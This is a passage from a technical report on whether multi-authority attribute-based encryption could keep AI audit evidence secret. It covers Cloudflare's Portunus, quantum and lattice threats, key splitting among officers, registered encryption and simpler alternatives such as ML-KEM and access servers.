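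Measurements of multi-authority schemes are scarcer. *ABE Cubed* (Argo, Venema and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had previously implemented a scheme that combined several authorities with support for NOT. It presents five new versions of one such scheme, originally designed in *ISABELLA* (Riepel, Venema and Verma, 2024), along with measurements and code in Rust. The full set of benchmarks takes about three days to run on a server because it varies several features of the policies and keys separately. The code could help an audit project compare schemes on policies like its own, but it is research software.

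### Cloudflare's Portunus

Cloudflare uses attribute-based encryption in a system called Portunus. The company's servers answer visitors on behalf of customers' websites, so they need the private keys that prove each website's identity. Some customers want Cloudflare to use those keys only in certain places, such as the European Union, or only in highly secure data centres.

A customer chooses a policy, such as "country: US or region: EU", and Cloudflare encrypts the website's key so that only servers satisfying the policy can decrypt it. Cloudflare then copies the encrypted key to every server. Each server holds attribute keys for its own location and other properties. A server that can't decrypt a website's key forwards the visitor's request to the nearest one that can.

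Cloudflare launched Portunus to customers in 2022 and runs it across more than 400 data centres. Ladd and colleagues report in their abstract that it handles millions of requests per second, but in a sample week in December 2022 they observed 100,000 per second, shared between Portunus and an older system. Few of these requests involve attribute-based decryption, because Portunus uses attribute-based encryption to protect a small number of intermediate keys, one or more for each policy, and the servers keep these keys in memory once they have decrypted them.

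The engineers chose attribute-based encryption because asking a central server for permission would slow down every connection, and visitors could lose access if that server failed. They also considered encrypting each website's key separately for every authorised data centre, but every server would have had to store all the copies, which would have taken up too much space.

Ladd and colleagues use one authority because splitting its role would have gained them little. The service that issues attribute keys is part of a larger one that already secures all of Cloudflare's critical internal systems, so an attacker who took over the larger service could do more harm than stealing attribute keys. Ladd and colleagues say that systems that need to divide this trust could use multi-authority encryption instead. An audit needs to divide it because developers and governments have no common authority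 that they all trust this much.

Portunus replaced Geo Key Manager, a system Cloudflare had run since 2017. Geo Key Manager did not resist collusion, so an attacker who broke into two servers might have combined the servers' keys to read something neither server could read alone. Cloudflare accepted this risk because the attribute-based schemes available when it designed Geo Key Manager were too inefficient for its needs. The risk would be harder to accept in an audit, where the people holding the keys work for different organisations and may have reasons to collude.

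Portunus took a small team several person-years to build. Ladd and colleagues struggled to turn an academic paper into working software, because papers often gave little guidance on choosing parameters and their notation sometimes hid large amounts of computation. Other engineers at Cloudflare were wary of the unfamiliar cryptography and tended to blame it for faults elsewhere, which delayed the launch. The team advises keeping everything else in such a system as simple as possible. In an audit system, each authority would have to run some of this software, and a small conflicts registry is unlikely to have engineers like Cloudflare's.

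### Standards and production use

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published two specifications for attribute-based encryption in 2018. TS 103 458 gives requirements for using it to protect personal data, and TS 103 532 describes how to use it for access control. Riepel and colleagues report that ETSI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have worked toward standards for attribute-based encryption, including multi-authority schemes.

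NIST's interest seems to be at an earlier stage. It has called for proposals for threshold schemes, which divide a cryptographic task among several parties. At a NIST event in September 2023, Venema discussed which developments in the field might suit that call (*A Bird's Eye View on Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption*, 2023). NIST does not appear to have a standard for any attribute-based scheme, which could be an obstacle for government bodies, since they often have to use approved cryptography. Ladd and colleagues also found that decision-makers were hesitant about pairings because the technique was unfamiliar and lacked a standard.

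No multi-authority attribute-based encryption scheme seems to be running in production, and large deployments of even single-authority schemes are rare. Ladd and colleagues say that Sieve and Excalibur, two earlier systems that used attribute-based encryption to control access to cloud data, never got beyond the laboratory. The first audit project to use a multi-authority scheme would therefore probably have to pay for its own software and security review, and would have no experience from similar systems to draw on when something failed.

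## How long would the encrypted evidence stay secret?

An encrypted file has to stay secret for as long as its contents could do harm. Anyone who copies it but can't break the encryption in 2027 can store it and try again later. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

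Different kinds of evidence need protection for different lengths of time. The lifetimes in this table are rough guesses.

| Evidence | What ends its sensitivity | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ways round the safety filters | The developer retires every model with the same weakness | A few years |
| Scaffolding and test methods | Rivals catch up or move on | A few years |
| Personal data | Very little while the person is alive | Decades |
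| Transcripts about pathogens | Very little, because the biology stays the same | Decades |

Developers may also have to keep the evidence for a long time. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, reports that hospitals, banks and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or longer because regulators require it. If AI evidence came under similar rules, thieves would have at least a decade to copy it.

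### What a quantum computer could do to pairings

The four credible schemes compared earlier use pairings, and a large quantum computer would break them all. In Lewko and Waters's scheme, an authority publishes g^y and e(g, g)^α and keeps y and α secret. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that recovers hidden exponents like these efficiently.

Suppose y is 4. The attacker knows g and g^4, and can therefore compute g^a · (g^4)^b = g^(a+4b) for any a and b. Raising a by 4 and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so the results repeat, and the size of the step reveals y. On a typical pairing curve, an ordinary computer would need about 2^128 attempts to find two inputs with the same result. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a combination of all the inputs and then extract the repeating pattern. The same method finds α in the target group.

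With α and y, the attacker has the authority's master key and can make attribute keys for anyone. The attacker needs only the public key to calculate α and y, so no insider has to help. One calculation exposes every file that depends on that key. Having several authorities hardly helps, because the attacker can repeat the calculation for each one. File 1 requires attributes from three authorities, so the attacker runs it three times.

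The symmetric encryption on the file itself would probably survive a quantum attack, because the best known quantum search for a 256-bit file key would still take about 2^128 steps. The weak point is the encrypted copy of the file key that travels with the file.

Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough for this attack, but governments are already planning for one. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to replacing vulnerable methods. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, which means people may keep using them if they accept some risk. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will no longer allow them after 2035. A pathogen transcript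 that a developer encrypts in 2027 and that stays dangerous for thirty years would need protection until 2057.

### Schemes that use lattices instead

The main alternative to pairings is a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE), which hides a secret list of numbers in equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and the arithmetic wraps round at 97, as a clock does at 12. The attacker sees 2x + 4y = 27 and x + 7y = 37, although the correct totals are 26 and 38. Solving the equations as they stand gives x = 72 and y = 92 instead of 3 and 5.

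An attacker could find two unknowns by trying every pair of numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret when there are many hundreds of unknowns, even with a quantum computer. Cryptographers call these schemes lattice-based because solving the equations amounts to finding the nearest point in a grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions.

*Decentralized Multi-Authority ABE for DNFs from LWE* (Datta, Komargodski and Waters, 2020) presents the first decentralised multi-authority scheme that relies on LWE instead of pairings. Any organisation can become an authority, and the security proof covers any number of colluding users as well as corrupt authorities. Two earlier lattice schemes needed a central body to create every authority's keys. One of them, by Kim, also let users choose an identity each time they requested a key, so it could not stop users from combining their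 keys.

The 2020 scheme accepts only policies written as a list of alternatives, each made of attributes joined by AND. All three example files have policies that fit this form. File 2's policy has three alternatives with two attributes each. But some short policies become much longer in this form. A policy that requires accreditation, clearance and expertise, and accepts each from any of three countries' bodies, has nine entries when written normally and 81 when written as a list of alternatives.

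The restriction comes from the errors in LWE. For the policy "(accredited OR cleared) AND independent", the usual matrix gives "accredited" and "cleared" the same row, (1, 1). An auditor who has both attributes but is not independent could subtract one row from the other, which cancels the shares and leaves only the small errors. Those errors can leak information. Datta and colleagues note that other cryptographers used such combinations to break an earlier lattice scheme by Boyen. Rewriting the policy as "(accredited AND independent) OR (cleared AND independent)" gives the two attributes different rows, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which don't cancel.

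A single-authority version of the scheme lifts this restriction by treating "accredited" and "not accredited" as separate attributes and making sure nobody gets keys for both. This doesn't seem to work with several authorities, because a corrupt authority could issue both keys to the same person.

This proof, like Rouselakis and Waters's, establishes only static security and treats the hash function as a random oracle. The setup fixes a maximum policy size. A larger maximum makes the public keys, auditors' keys and encrypted files larger.

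No one seems to have implemented the scheme, and its keys would probably be enormous because they contain large matrices. For illustration, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 50,000 columns of 50-bit numbers takes about 300 megabytes, while a public key for one attribute in the 2025 pairing scheme takes 288 bytes.

*Multi-Authority ABE from Lattices without Random Oracles* (Waters, Wee and Wu, 2022) gives a scheme that supports the same kinds of policy without a random oracle, relying instead on a newer assumption called evasive LWE. Here too, the proof requires the attacker to choose which authorities to corrupt at the start, and the scheme is no closer to practical use.

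In these schemes, a key is often a matrix K of small numbers that converts one public matrix, B, into another, P. An encrypted file contains a secret multiplied by B, with small errors added. Someone with K can turn this into the secret multiplied by P, again with small errors. Evasive LWE assumes that K is useful only for this conversion. If the converted values look random with fresh errors, giving the attacker K should reveal nothing more.

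This assumption covers many ways of choosing P, and it is false for some of them. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (Döttling, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to every known "private-coin" version, in which the attacker can't see the random choices behind P. Waters, Wee and Wu's scheme appears to need only a "public-coin" version, in which the attacker sees all those choices, so the counterexample doesn't break it. Still, evasive LWE was proposed only in 2022, and related versions had been disproved by 2025, so relying on it for files that must stay secret for thirty years would be unwise.

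The inner-product scheme mentioned earlier, a later lattice scheme, gives key holders the result of a calculation on encrypted numbers rather than access to a file.

### The discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattices, including a quantum attack on structured lattices. In a structured lattice, the equations reuse the same coefficients in a shifted order, which saves a lot of space. ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on a secret key, uses structured lattices called module lattices.

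CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, describes the attack as quasi-polynomial. The number of steps it needs therefore grows much more slowly than an exponential attack's as the size of the structure, n, increases. If it took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number from 2^64 to 2^81, while an attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

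The real formula is much less favourable to the attacker. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding more components, so the attack's slower growth in n does not directly weaken the standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve soon.

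Neither multi-authority lattice scheme relies on structured lattices. Datta, Komargodski and Waters use plain LWE, and Waters, Wee and Wu use a variant of it. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems that use them. That evidence applies less well to the 2020 scheme by Datta, Komargodski and Waters, because its proof needs errors that are extremely small compared with the number at which the arithmetic wraps round, and smaller errors make the equations easier to solve.

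Switching to structured lattices would shrink the scheme's huge keys but also expose it to this kind of attack. CIRG mentions that other researchers have recently found slightly faster non-quantum attacks on these lattices.

A separate set of discoveries could matter more for pairings. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed. The companies said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithms, so nobody outside the small group with access to the findings knows whether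 the flaws affect pairings.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Latacora (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*. If they are right, pairing curves may be weaker too. A faster way to find hidden exponents on any elliptic curve would weaken them, but an attack that exploits something peculiar to P-256 might not.

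An attacker can also break a pairing-based scheme by finding exponents in either of its two groups. Finding them in the target group lets the attacker recover an authority's master key. In the elliptic-curve group, the attacker can recover r₁ from g^r₁, the part of the encrypted file that helps auditors remove a mask. Raising the published e(g, g)^α₁ to the power r₁ gives the mask, and removing it exposes the share. An attacker who does this for every row can open the file without any attribute keys. A developer would therefore be wise to wait for more details before encrypting dangerous evidence with pairings alone.

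### Partial remedies

The simplest precaution is to keep strangers from copying the encrypted files. The developer could store them on servers that only auditors can log in to, and send them over connections that use ML-KEM. But whoever runs the servers could then delay or refuse access, which the encryption was supposed to prevent. A storage company, regulator or university that holds a copy it can't read today might also be able to read it once it has a quantum computer.

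A second layer of encryption gives stronger protection. The developer can split the file key into two numbers, both needed to open the file, then encrypt one under the policy and protect the other with ML-KEM for each named auditor. An outsider would have to break both schemes. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and using the highest security level an application can support. At ML-KEM's highest level, the second layer would add about 1.6 kilobytes per auditor for each file, or roughly 100 megabytes for 50 auditors and 1,300 transcripts.

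However, ML-KEM works with named readers, so the developer could no longer encrypt evidence for investigators who hadn't been appointed yet. The developer could instead protect the second number for a gatekeeper, who would pass it on to them once they were appointed. The gatekeeper couldn't read the file while the pairing layer remained secure, but could block an investigation by refusing to pass the number on.

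If the pairing layer failed, the ML-KEM layer would still keep out strangers but would not enforce the policy. Suppose the developer gave an auditor the second number for File 1 before the auditor was cleared, expecting the policy to keep the file closed until then. With a quantum computer, the auditor could open the file without clearance.

Neither a second layer nor re-encryption can protect copies that thieves already have.

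Deleting evidence on schedule leaves less time for someone to copy it. The developer has to delete the encrypted files, because destroying the authorities' master keys would not stop an attacker who could recalculate those keys from the public keys. But deletion removes evidence that a later investigation might need, and it may break record-keeping rules. The developer could delete the pathogen transcripts early and keep the less dangerous logs and scores, but auditors could then no longer check the scores against the transcripts.

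If the developer kept the signed list of file fingerprints proposed earlier, it would also have to protect the signatures. Kao warns that attackers could save today's records and forge signatures on them when quantum computers arrive. One remedy is to re-sign old records with a post-quantum method, in a trusted environment, before then. This works because people checking a record can insist on the new signature. Re-encrypting a file would not protect copies already stolen, because the thief can ignore the newer version.

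## Can the trust placed in key issuers be reduced?

An authority can misuse its master key to make attribute keys in secret, and no choice of curve or lattice protects evidence from this. Splitting the master key among several people makes this misuse harder, and also logging every key the authority issues makes it harder still. A newer kind of encryption has no master key, but an auditor who joins late can't open earlier files.

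### Splitting one authority's master key

In Lewko and Waters's scheme, the master key for the attribute "accredited" is a pair of numbers, α and y. The accreditation body can give each of five officers a share of both numbers, so that any three can make an attribute key together while any two learn nothing about α or y.

This again hides a secret as the height at which a graph crosses the vertical axis, but the rule requires three officers, so the graph is a curve that takes three points to determine instead of a line. Suppose α is 7 and y is 4. The body hides them in the curves 7 + 2x + x² and 4 + x + 2x², and gives each officer the height of both curves where x is that officer's number.

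| Officer | Share of α | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 22 | 25 |
| 4 | 31 | 40 |
| 5 | 42 | 59 |

Ann then gets her key in four steps:

1. She applies to officers 1, 2 and 3, who each check that she is accredited.
2. Each officer makes a partial key from their own shares. Officer 1 computes g^10 · H(Ann)^7, officer 2 computes g^15 · H(Ann)^14, and officer 3 computes g^22 · H(Ann)^25.
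3. The officers encrypt the partial keys with Ann's ordinary public key and send them to her.
4. Ann cubes the first partial key, divides by the cube of the second and multiplies by the third.

In the exponents, the last step gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7 and 3 × 7 − 3 × 14 + 25 = 4. Ann therefore holds g^7 · H(Ann)^4, the same key that a single officer with the whole master key would have made. Any other three officers can do the same with different weights. The officers never assemble the master key, and developers encrypt as before because the public key is the same.

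The encryption in step 3 matters because anyone who collected three partial keys could use Ann's key. If each officer also publishes a public key for their own shares, Ann can check every partial key with a pairing and identify an officer who sent a bad one.

Whoever draws the curves knows the whole master key, so the officers should draw them jointly. Each of the five officers draws a random curve and privately gives every officer one point on it. Each officer then adds up the points they receive. The master key is the sum of the five curves' starting heights, and nobody knows that sum.

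A similar system already exists outside auditing. *vetKeys* (Cerulli, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) splits the master key of an identity-based scheme, where a key depends only on a name, among the computers that run a blockchain. Each computer sends the user an encrypted share of the user's key, and anyone can verify the share without seeing what it contains. The Internet Computer, a blockchain, offers this as a service. According to its documentation, a quorum of computers has to cooperate and none of them sees the finished key. A key in the vetKeys scheme has the form H(name)^y, and a Lewko-Waters key has only one more factor. Rouselakis and Waters's keys also contain a random number t, but each officer can choose their own t and the same weights will combine these numbers.

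If each authority splits its own key, the authorities stay independent of one another. The three authorities in the example could instead share one master key for a single-authority scheme, but then all three would have to take part whenever an auditor asked for a key.

### How many officers an attacker needs

If every authority uses a three-of-five split, an outsider must corrupt three officers of the accreditation body to read File 3. To read File 1, the outsider must corrupt nine officers, three at each authority. An auditor who already has two of the three attributes must corrupt only three officers, all at the authority that issues the third.

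Suppose each officer independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the same chance assumed earlier for a whole authority. The probability that at least three of the five are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The split also makes the authority more reliable, because it fails to issue keys only if at least three officers fail.

| | One holder per authority | Three of five officers |
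|---|---|---|
| An outsider can read File 3 | 5% | 0.12% |
| Someone who is only "cleared" can read File 2 | 9.75% | 0.23% |
| Someone "cleared" and "independent" can read File 1 | 5% | 0.12% |
| A fully qualified auditor gets enough keys for File 1 | 85.7% | 99.7% |

These figures are too optimistic if the officers work in the same building for the same director. An additional 1% chance that someone orders all five to issue a key, or that a flaw in their software exposes every share, would raise the 0.12% to about 1.1%. A split inside one organisation protects it from a thief or a rogue employee but does little against its own management or government. Five institutions in different countries would be harder to coerce, though a security service is unlikely to let foreign bodies help decide who gets a clearance.

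Splitting a key also makes it easier to replace an institution, even for files the developer has already handed out. If five institutions share one master key and one closes, the others can give a share to a successor, which can then help issue keys that open the old files.

To do this, they draw new curves with the same starting heights and give everyone new shares. If the new curve for α is 7 + 5x + 3x², officer 3's share changes from 22 to 49. A thief who has the old shares of officers 1 and 2 and the new share of officer 3 gets 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 49 = 34 instead of 7. If the shares change regularly, a thief therefore has to steal three within the same period. Three old shares still give 7, however, so at least three of the five officers must destroy theirs after each change.

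The security proofs don't quite cover this arrangement because they treat each authority as either wholly honest or wholly corrupt. Datta and colleagues let the attacker corrupt authorities at any time, but someone would have to extend their proof to an attacker who holds two of an authority's five shares.

### Logging every key

Each authority could publish a log that lists the identifier, attribute and date of every key it issues, but not the keys themselves. If the accreditation body issued an "accredited" key to someone who had never applied, developers and other auditors might notice the entry.

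The log alone would reveal mistakes but not deliberate forgery, because someone with the whole master key can forge a key without logging it, and decryption doesn't check the log.

A log is much more useful once the authority has split its master key among several officers, because honest officers can refuse any request that is not in the log. With a three-of-five split, issuing an unlogged key would take at least three corrupt officers.

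*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a system of this kind in which "trustees" decrypt individual files. The trustees are automatic programs that each hold a share of a decryption key. Before using its share, a trustee checks that the request is in the log and that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries. It stores a short fingerprint of the last version of the log it checked, and the log's operator has to prove that the current version extends that one. The system relies on the trustees behaving correctly.

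An authority could use the same check for issuing attribute keys. For example, the clearance office could write α as the sum of two numbers, keep one and share the other among four outside trustees so that any two of them could use it. It would do the same with y. The office, not the trustees, would still decide whom to clear, so a security service might accept trustees more readily than a foreign partner with a vote. Issuing a key would require both the office and two trustees, so the office could not issue one secretly unless it corrupted two trustees.

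The log's operator might show the trustees a version with a false entry and show everyone else a version without it. The trustees and the developers should regularly compare fingerprints of their versions of the log to catch this. The trustees could also wait two days after an entry appears before helping to make the key, which would give others time to object.

A public list of people with clearances would help foreign intelligence services choose whom to bribe. The clearance office could log code numbers instead of names, but outsiders could then check little more than the total. If the office reported 50 cleared auditors and the log had 51 entries, outsiders would know something was wrong but not which entry was false.

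### Auditors who make their own keys

Hohenberger, Lu and colleagues remove the master key in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (2023). They point out that if several bodies share or divide the power to issue keys, a large enough group of corrupt ones can still read the files. In their scheme, auditors make their own secret keys and send the matching public keys to a curator. The curator checks each auditor's attributes and combines the public keys into one short key, which developers use to encrypt files.

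Suppose three auditors register. Each chooses a secret number and has a slot number for their place in the system. As before, the real scheme hides all these numbers in exponents.

| Auditor | Secret number | Slot number | Accredited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | No |
| Cara | 9 | 8 | No |

The curator adds up the secret numbers to get 19. For the attribute "accredited", it adds up the slot numbers of everyone who lacks the attribute and gets 3 + 8 = 11. When a developer encrypts a file for accredited auditors, both totals become part of the mask on the file key, and a reader has to cancel both.

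The curator gives each auditor helper data for cancelling these numbers. Ann's helper data cancels 15 of the 19, the sum of the other auditors' secret numbers (6 + 9), and she cancels the remaining 4 with her own secret. Her helper data also cancels all of the 11, so she can open the file. Ben can cancel the 19 in the same way, but his helper data cancels only Cara's 8 from the 11. He can't cancel his own 3, and so can't open the file, because the system's public parameters contain what an auditor needs to cancel anyone else's slot number but never the auditor's own. He also can't use Ann's helper data, because it contains another hidden number specific to her slot.

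The curator uses no secret information, so anyone can repeat its calculation and check the combined key. An attacker who breaks into the curator's computers finds nothing that can decrypt the files.

The combined key changes when new auditors register, so existing auditors sometimes need new helper data. To limit this, Hohenberger and colleagues run several copies of the scheme, with places for one auditor, two, four and so on. A system with 64 places has seven copies, and each auditor needs new helper data at most seven times. However, the developer has to encrypt each file key seven times.

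### What registration costs an audit

An auditor who registers after the developer has encrypted a file can't open it, because the combined key the developer used didn't include the auditor's key. This also protects past files from a corrupt curator. *Reducing the CRS Size in Registered ABE Systems* explains that someone who takes over the curator can't read them but could register a key that opens all future files.

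This is a serious drawback for audits because investigators appointed after an incident would need the developer to encrypt the evidence again, and the developer could refuse. The developer could also shut out an auditor it disliked by continuing to use a combined key from before that auditor registered.

The scheme also needs a one-time trusted setup. Its formulas imply that anyone who kept the number α from this setup could open every file. Hohenberger and colleagues suggest that several parties could run the setup jointly so that none of them learns α.

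The size of the public parameters is less of a problem for audits. In the original design, they grow with the square of the number of users. For 100,000 users, Garg and colleagues cut them from 447 gigabytes to 3.8 gigabytes. At the same rate of growth, the original design would need only about 110 kilobytes for 50 auditors. Stracovsky, Waters and Wu, in *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS*, slow the growth so that the parameters increase in proportion to the number of users. They judge pairing-based registered schemes about as efficient as ordinary attribute-based encryption. To their knowledge, nobody has successfully implemented the calculations that the lattice versions need, so the practical schemes remain open to attack by a quantum computer.

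### Several curators

In the original scheme, one curator manages every attribute. *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (Lu, Waters and Wu, 2025) allows any number of curators, who don't have to coordinate. Ann could register with the accreditation body and the clearance office under one global identifier, and a developer could require both attributes. As in Lewko and Waters's scheme, blinding terms cancel only if both attributes belong to the same identifier.

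Unlike that scheme, this one doesn't need a random oracle. Lewko and Waters rejected a simple formula for hashing identifiers because a large enough group of users could collude to defeat it. In the registered scheme, auditors can't combine registrations from different slots, and each authority has only one auditor per slot. If a policy names two attributes, at most two identifiers can therefore be combined in any slot, so a formula that resists collusion between two users is enough. Policies that name more attributes need a more complicated formula and larger public parameters.

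The slots cause another difficulty. Ann has to occupy the same slot at both authorities, but if they don't communicate, one might give her slot to someone else. Lu and colleagues solve this by assigning each identifier a set of slots. If Ann has slots 1, 2 and 3, Ben has 3, 4 and 5, and Cara has 1, 5 and 6, each has one slot that neither of the others can take. Auditors register a key in every slot in their set, which requires many more slots and larger public parameters. Auditors also need these parameters to decrypt, whereas a short key is enough in the single-curator scheme. A handful of audit authorities could probably avoid most of this by agreeing on a numbered list of auditors.

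The pairing version fixes the maximum number of users at setup and uses a slow composite-order group made from four primes. Lu and colleagues also give a version with no limit on users, based on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but can't learn what it hides. Each encrypted file is a scrambled program that checks the auditor's keys and registrations before releasing the contents. Obfuscation is even further from practical use than the lattice schemes, so this version shows only that such a system is possible.

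### Secret and visible misconduct

Someone still has to decide whether an auditor is accredited. A dishonest curator can register an invented auditor as "accredited", and that auditor's key will open File 3 if the developer encrypts it after the registration. For files encrypted after false registrations, an attacker needs as many corrupt authorities as in Lewko and Waters's scheme.

However, a false registration is public. A developer can check the list of accredited auditors before encrypting a file, and wait if it finds a name it can't explain. It should also recalculate the combined key, because the security proof assumes that every curator calculates it correctly.

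| Arrangement | Who can make a false "accredited" key | Can others see it? | Files the key opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One master key | Anyone who has it | No | Old and new |
| Three-of-five split | Any three officers | No | Old and new |
| Three-of-five split with a log | Any three officers | Only if an honest officer has to take part | Old and new |
| Registered encryption | The curator | Yes | Only those encrypted later |

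Public records help only if someone checks them and can tell that an entry is false. If a government registers an intelligence officer under a cover identity with a plausible career, the entry will look like any other. If the accreditation body takes a bribe to approve a real but incompetent firm, outsiders may see only poor judgement. Public records should work best against invented people and against keys made by someone who has broken into an authority, because the authority would notice an entry it hadn't approved.

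A split master key with a log seems better for audits than registered encryption. It protects less well against a corrupt authority, but it lets investigators appointed later open old files without the developer's help.

### Tracing a leaked key

Lewko and Waters's scheme appears to make it easy to identify the owner of a "cleared" key found for sale. A key K belongs to Ann if e(K, g) equals e(g, g)^α · e(H(Ann), g^y), and anyone can check this with the clearance office's public key. An investigator could therefore test the key against each auditor in turn.

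But Ann can disguise her keys before she sells them. She picks a random number, say 4, and multiplies H(Ann) by g^4. She then multiplies each of her attribute keys by (g^y)^4, taking g^y from the issuing authority's public key. The altered keys work with the new element as the originals did with H(Ann), so a buyer can decrypt with them, but they match nobody on the investigator's list. Ann can't make them match Ben, because she doesn't know which exponent, in place of 4, would turn H(Ann) into H(Ben).

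Other schemes add a mark that is meant to survive. In *Multi-Authority Ciphertext-Policy Attribute Based Encryption With Accountability* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a central authority assigns each user a number, puts it in the user's key and records who has which number in a table. The scheme disguises the number in the key by adding a random one, which the paper treats both as the user's secret and as part of the master key. The authority needs the random number to recover the entry in its table, but if it knows that number, it can also make a key with Ann's mark and blame her for the leak. The scheme avoids this problem only by assuming that the central authority is fully trustworthy, which would defeat the purpose of having several authorities in an audit.

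An accountable scheme is designed to show whether a leaked key came from the user or the authority. For example, a user named Ann helps choose a number in her key without revealing the number to the authority. If her number is 6 and a leaked key in her name contains 9, the authority probably made the leaked key. This may deter an authority from selling keys, but as Hohenberger and colleagues note, the authority can still decrypt.

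Tracing also requires someone to find a leaked key, usually in its original form. A spy who uses a forged key in private leaves nothing to trace, and an auditor can sell the decrypted transcripts or their file keys instead of their own secret key. Registered encryption does make a leaked key better evidence, because no authority had a copy of it. If Ann's secret key appears for sale, it came from Ann or someone who got it from her, but the authorities would still have to find out whether she sold it or a thief broke into her computer.

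## Would a simpler arrangement protect the evidence as well?

MA-ABE requires master keys, shared identifiers and unfamiliar software because it lets a developer encrypt evidence for readers it can't yet name. If the developer can name them, it may not need MA-ABE. Five other arrangements could protect the same files. They differ in who could read a file without permission, whether someone can revoke an auditor's access immediately, whether anyone records each reading, whether auditors appointed later can read the files, and how mature the tools are.

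### Encrypting to named auditors

The developer can encrypt each file key separately for each auditor. ML-KEM-768 is the middle of the three strengths of ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard. With it, the developer uses an auditor's public key to produce a random 32-byte secret and a message from which only that auditor can recover the secret. The message is 1,088 bytes long, according to Open Quantum Safe's *ML-KEM*. The developer then encrypts the file key with the secret.

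For 1,000 files and 50 auditors, the messages add about 54 MB and the encrypted file keys another 2 MB. The developer could avoid most of this by sending each auditor one message and using the same secret to encrypt all of that auditor's file keys, which would reduce the messages to 54 KB.

Outside bodies can still vouch for auditors. The clearance office signs a statement that the owner of a public key is cleared, and the developer checks the signature before adding that person. A corrupt office could sign a false statement, but the developer would see the name on it. The office couldn't secretly open files, because there is no master key.

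Attributes are unnecessary when the list of auditors is short and known, and the developer is willing, or legally obliged, to add anyone appointed later. The investigation at OpenAI involved three people whose names the company knew, so attributes would have added nothing. Giving one more auditor access to 1,000 files should take a computer less than a second. Attributes are useful when the developer might refuse to add an auditor, or might no longer exist.

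The developer can revoke an auditor's access to new files by no longer encrypting them for that auditor, without waiting for an epoch to end. Old files are no easier to protect than under MA-ABE, because the auditor's private key still opens any copy that was encrypted for that auditor.

### A server that checks every request

An access server stores or can recover the file keys and releases one only after checking the reader's credentials. OpenTDF publishes the Trusted Data Format, an open format for this arrangement. The developer can encrypt a file, attach a policy and encrypt the file key with the server's public key, all offline. A reader who receives the file asks the server for the key. The server can log every request, and the data owner can withdraw access after the file has been shared.

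This stops a dismissed auditor from opening any more files, but not from using file keys they have already saved. The log also helps reveal stolen credentials, because Ann can see requests in her name that she didn't make. With MA-ABE, a thief could use her keys on another computer without leaving any record.

However, whoever runs the server can release a key to themselves and leave it out of the log, and a government can order them to do so. They would also need a copy of the encrypted file to read the data, so the files should be stored elsewhere. If the developer runs the server, it can refuse any auditor and see from the log which files the investigators open first. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explains that evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their test questions, and the log could reveal those methods. A neutral operator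 could keep the log from the developer until the audit ends.

The tools for a simpler arrangement are mature. Virtru's page *Trusted Data Format* claims that the format, which the company's co-founder created, has thousands of users, including the US intelligence community. Cloudflare avoided a central server because any delay or outage would affect visitors to its customers' websites. An audit has far fewer readers, and most could wait a few hours for a repair.

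### Custodians who must act together

The developer can split a file key among several servers so that no single operator can recover it. *Dynamic KAS selection Mappings*, product documentation from the security company Stormshield, gives an example in which each organisation runs its own key server. Either of two partner companies can open a document, but only if the legal and security departments' servers also release their shares of the key.

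The three audit authorities could each run such a server. Opening File 1 would require a share from each. For File 2, which accepts any two attributes, the developer would split the file key into three shares and lock each for a different pair of servers, so that either server in the pair could release it. Any two servers could supply all three shares, but one server alone could supply only two.

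If each server in this arrangement checks only its own attribute, an auditor who is accredited and cleared can collect two shares of File 1's key and get the third from a colleague who is only independent. To prevent this, every server must use credentials signed by the other authorities to check that the requester alone satisfies the whole policy, so the colleague gets no share. With this check, an attacker needs to corrupt as many authorities as under MA-ABE.

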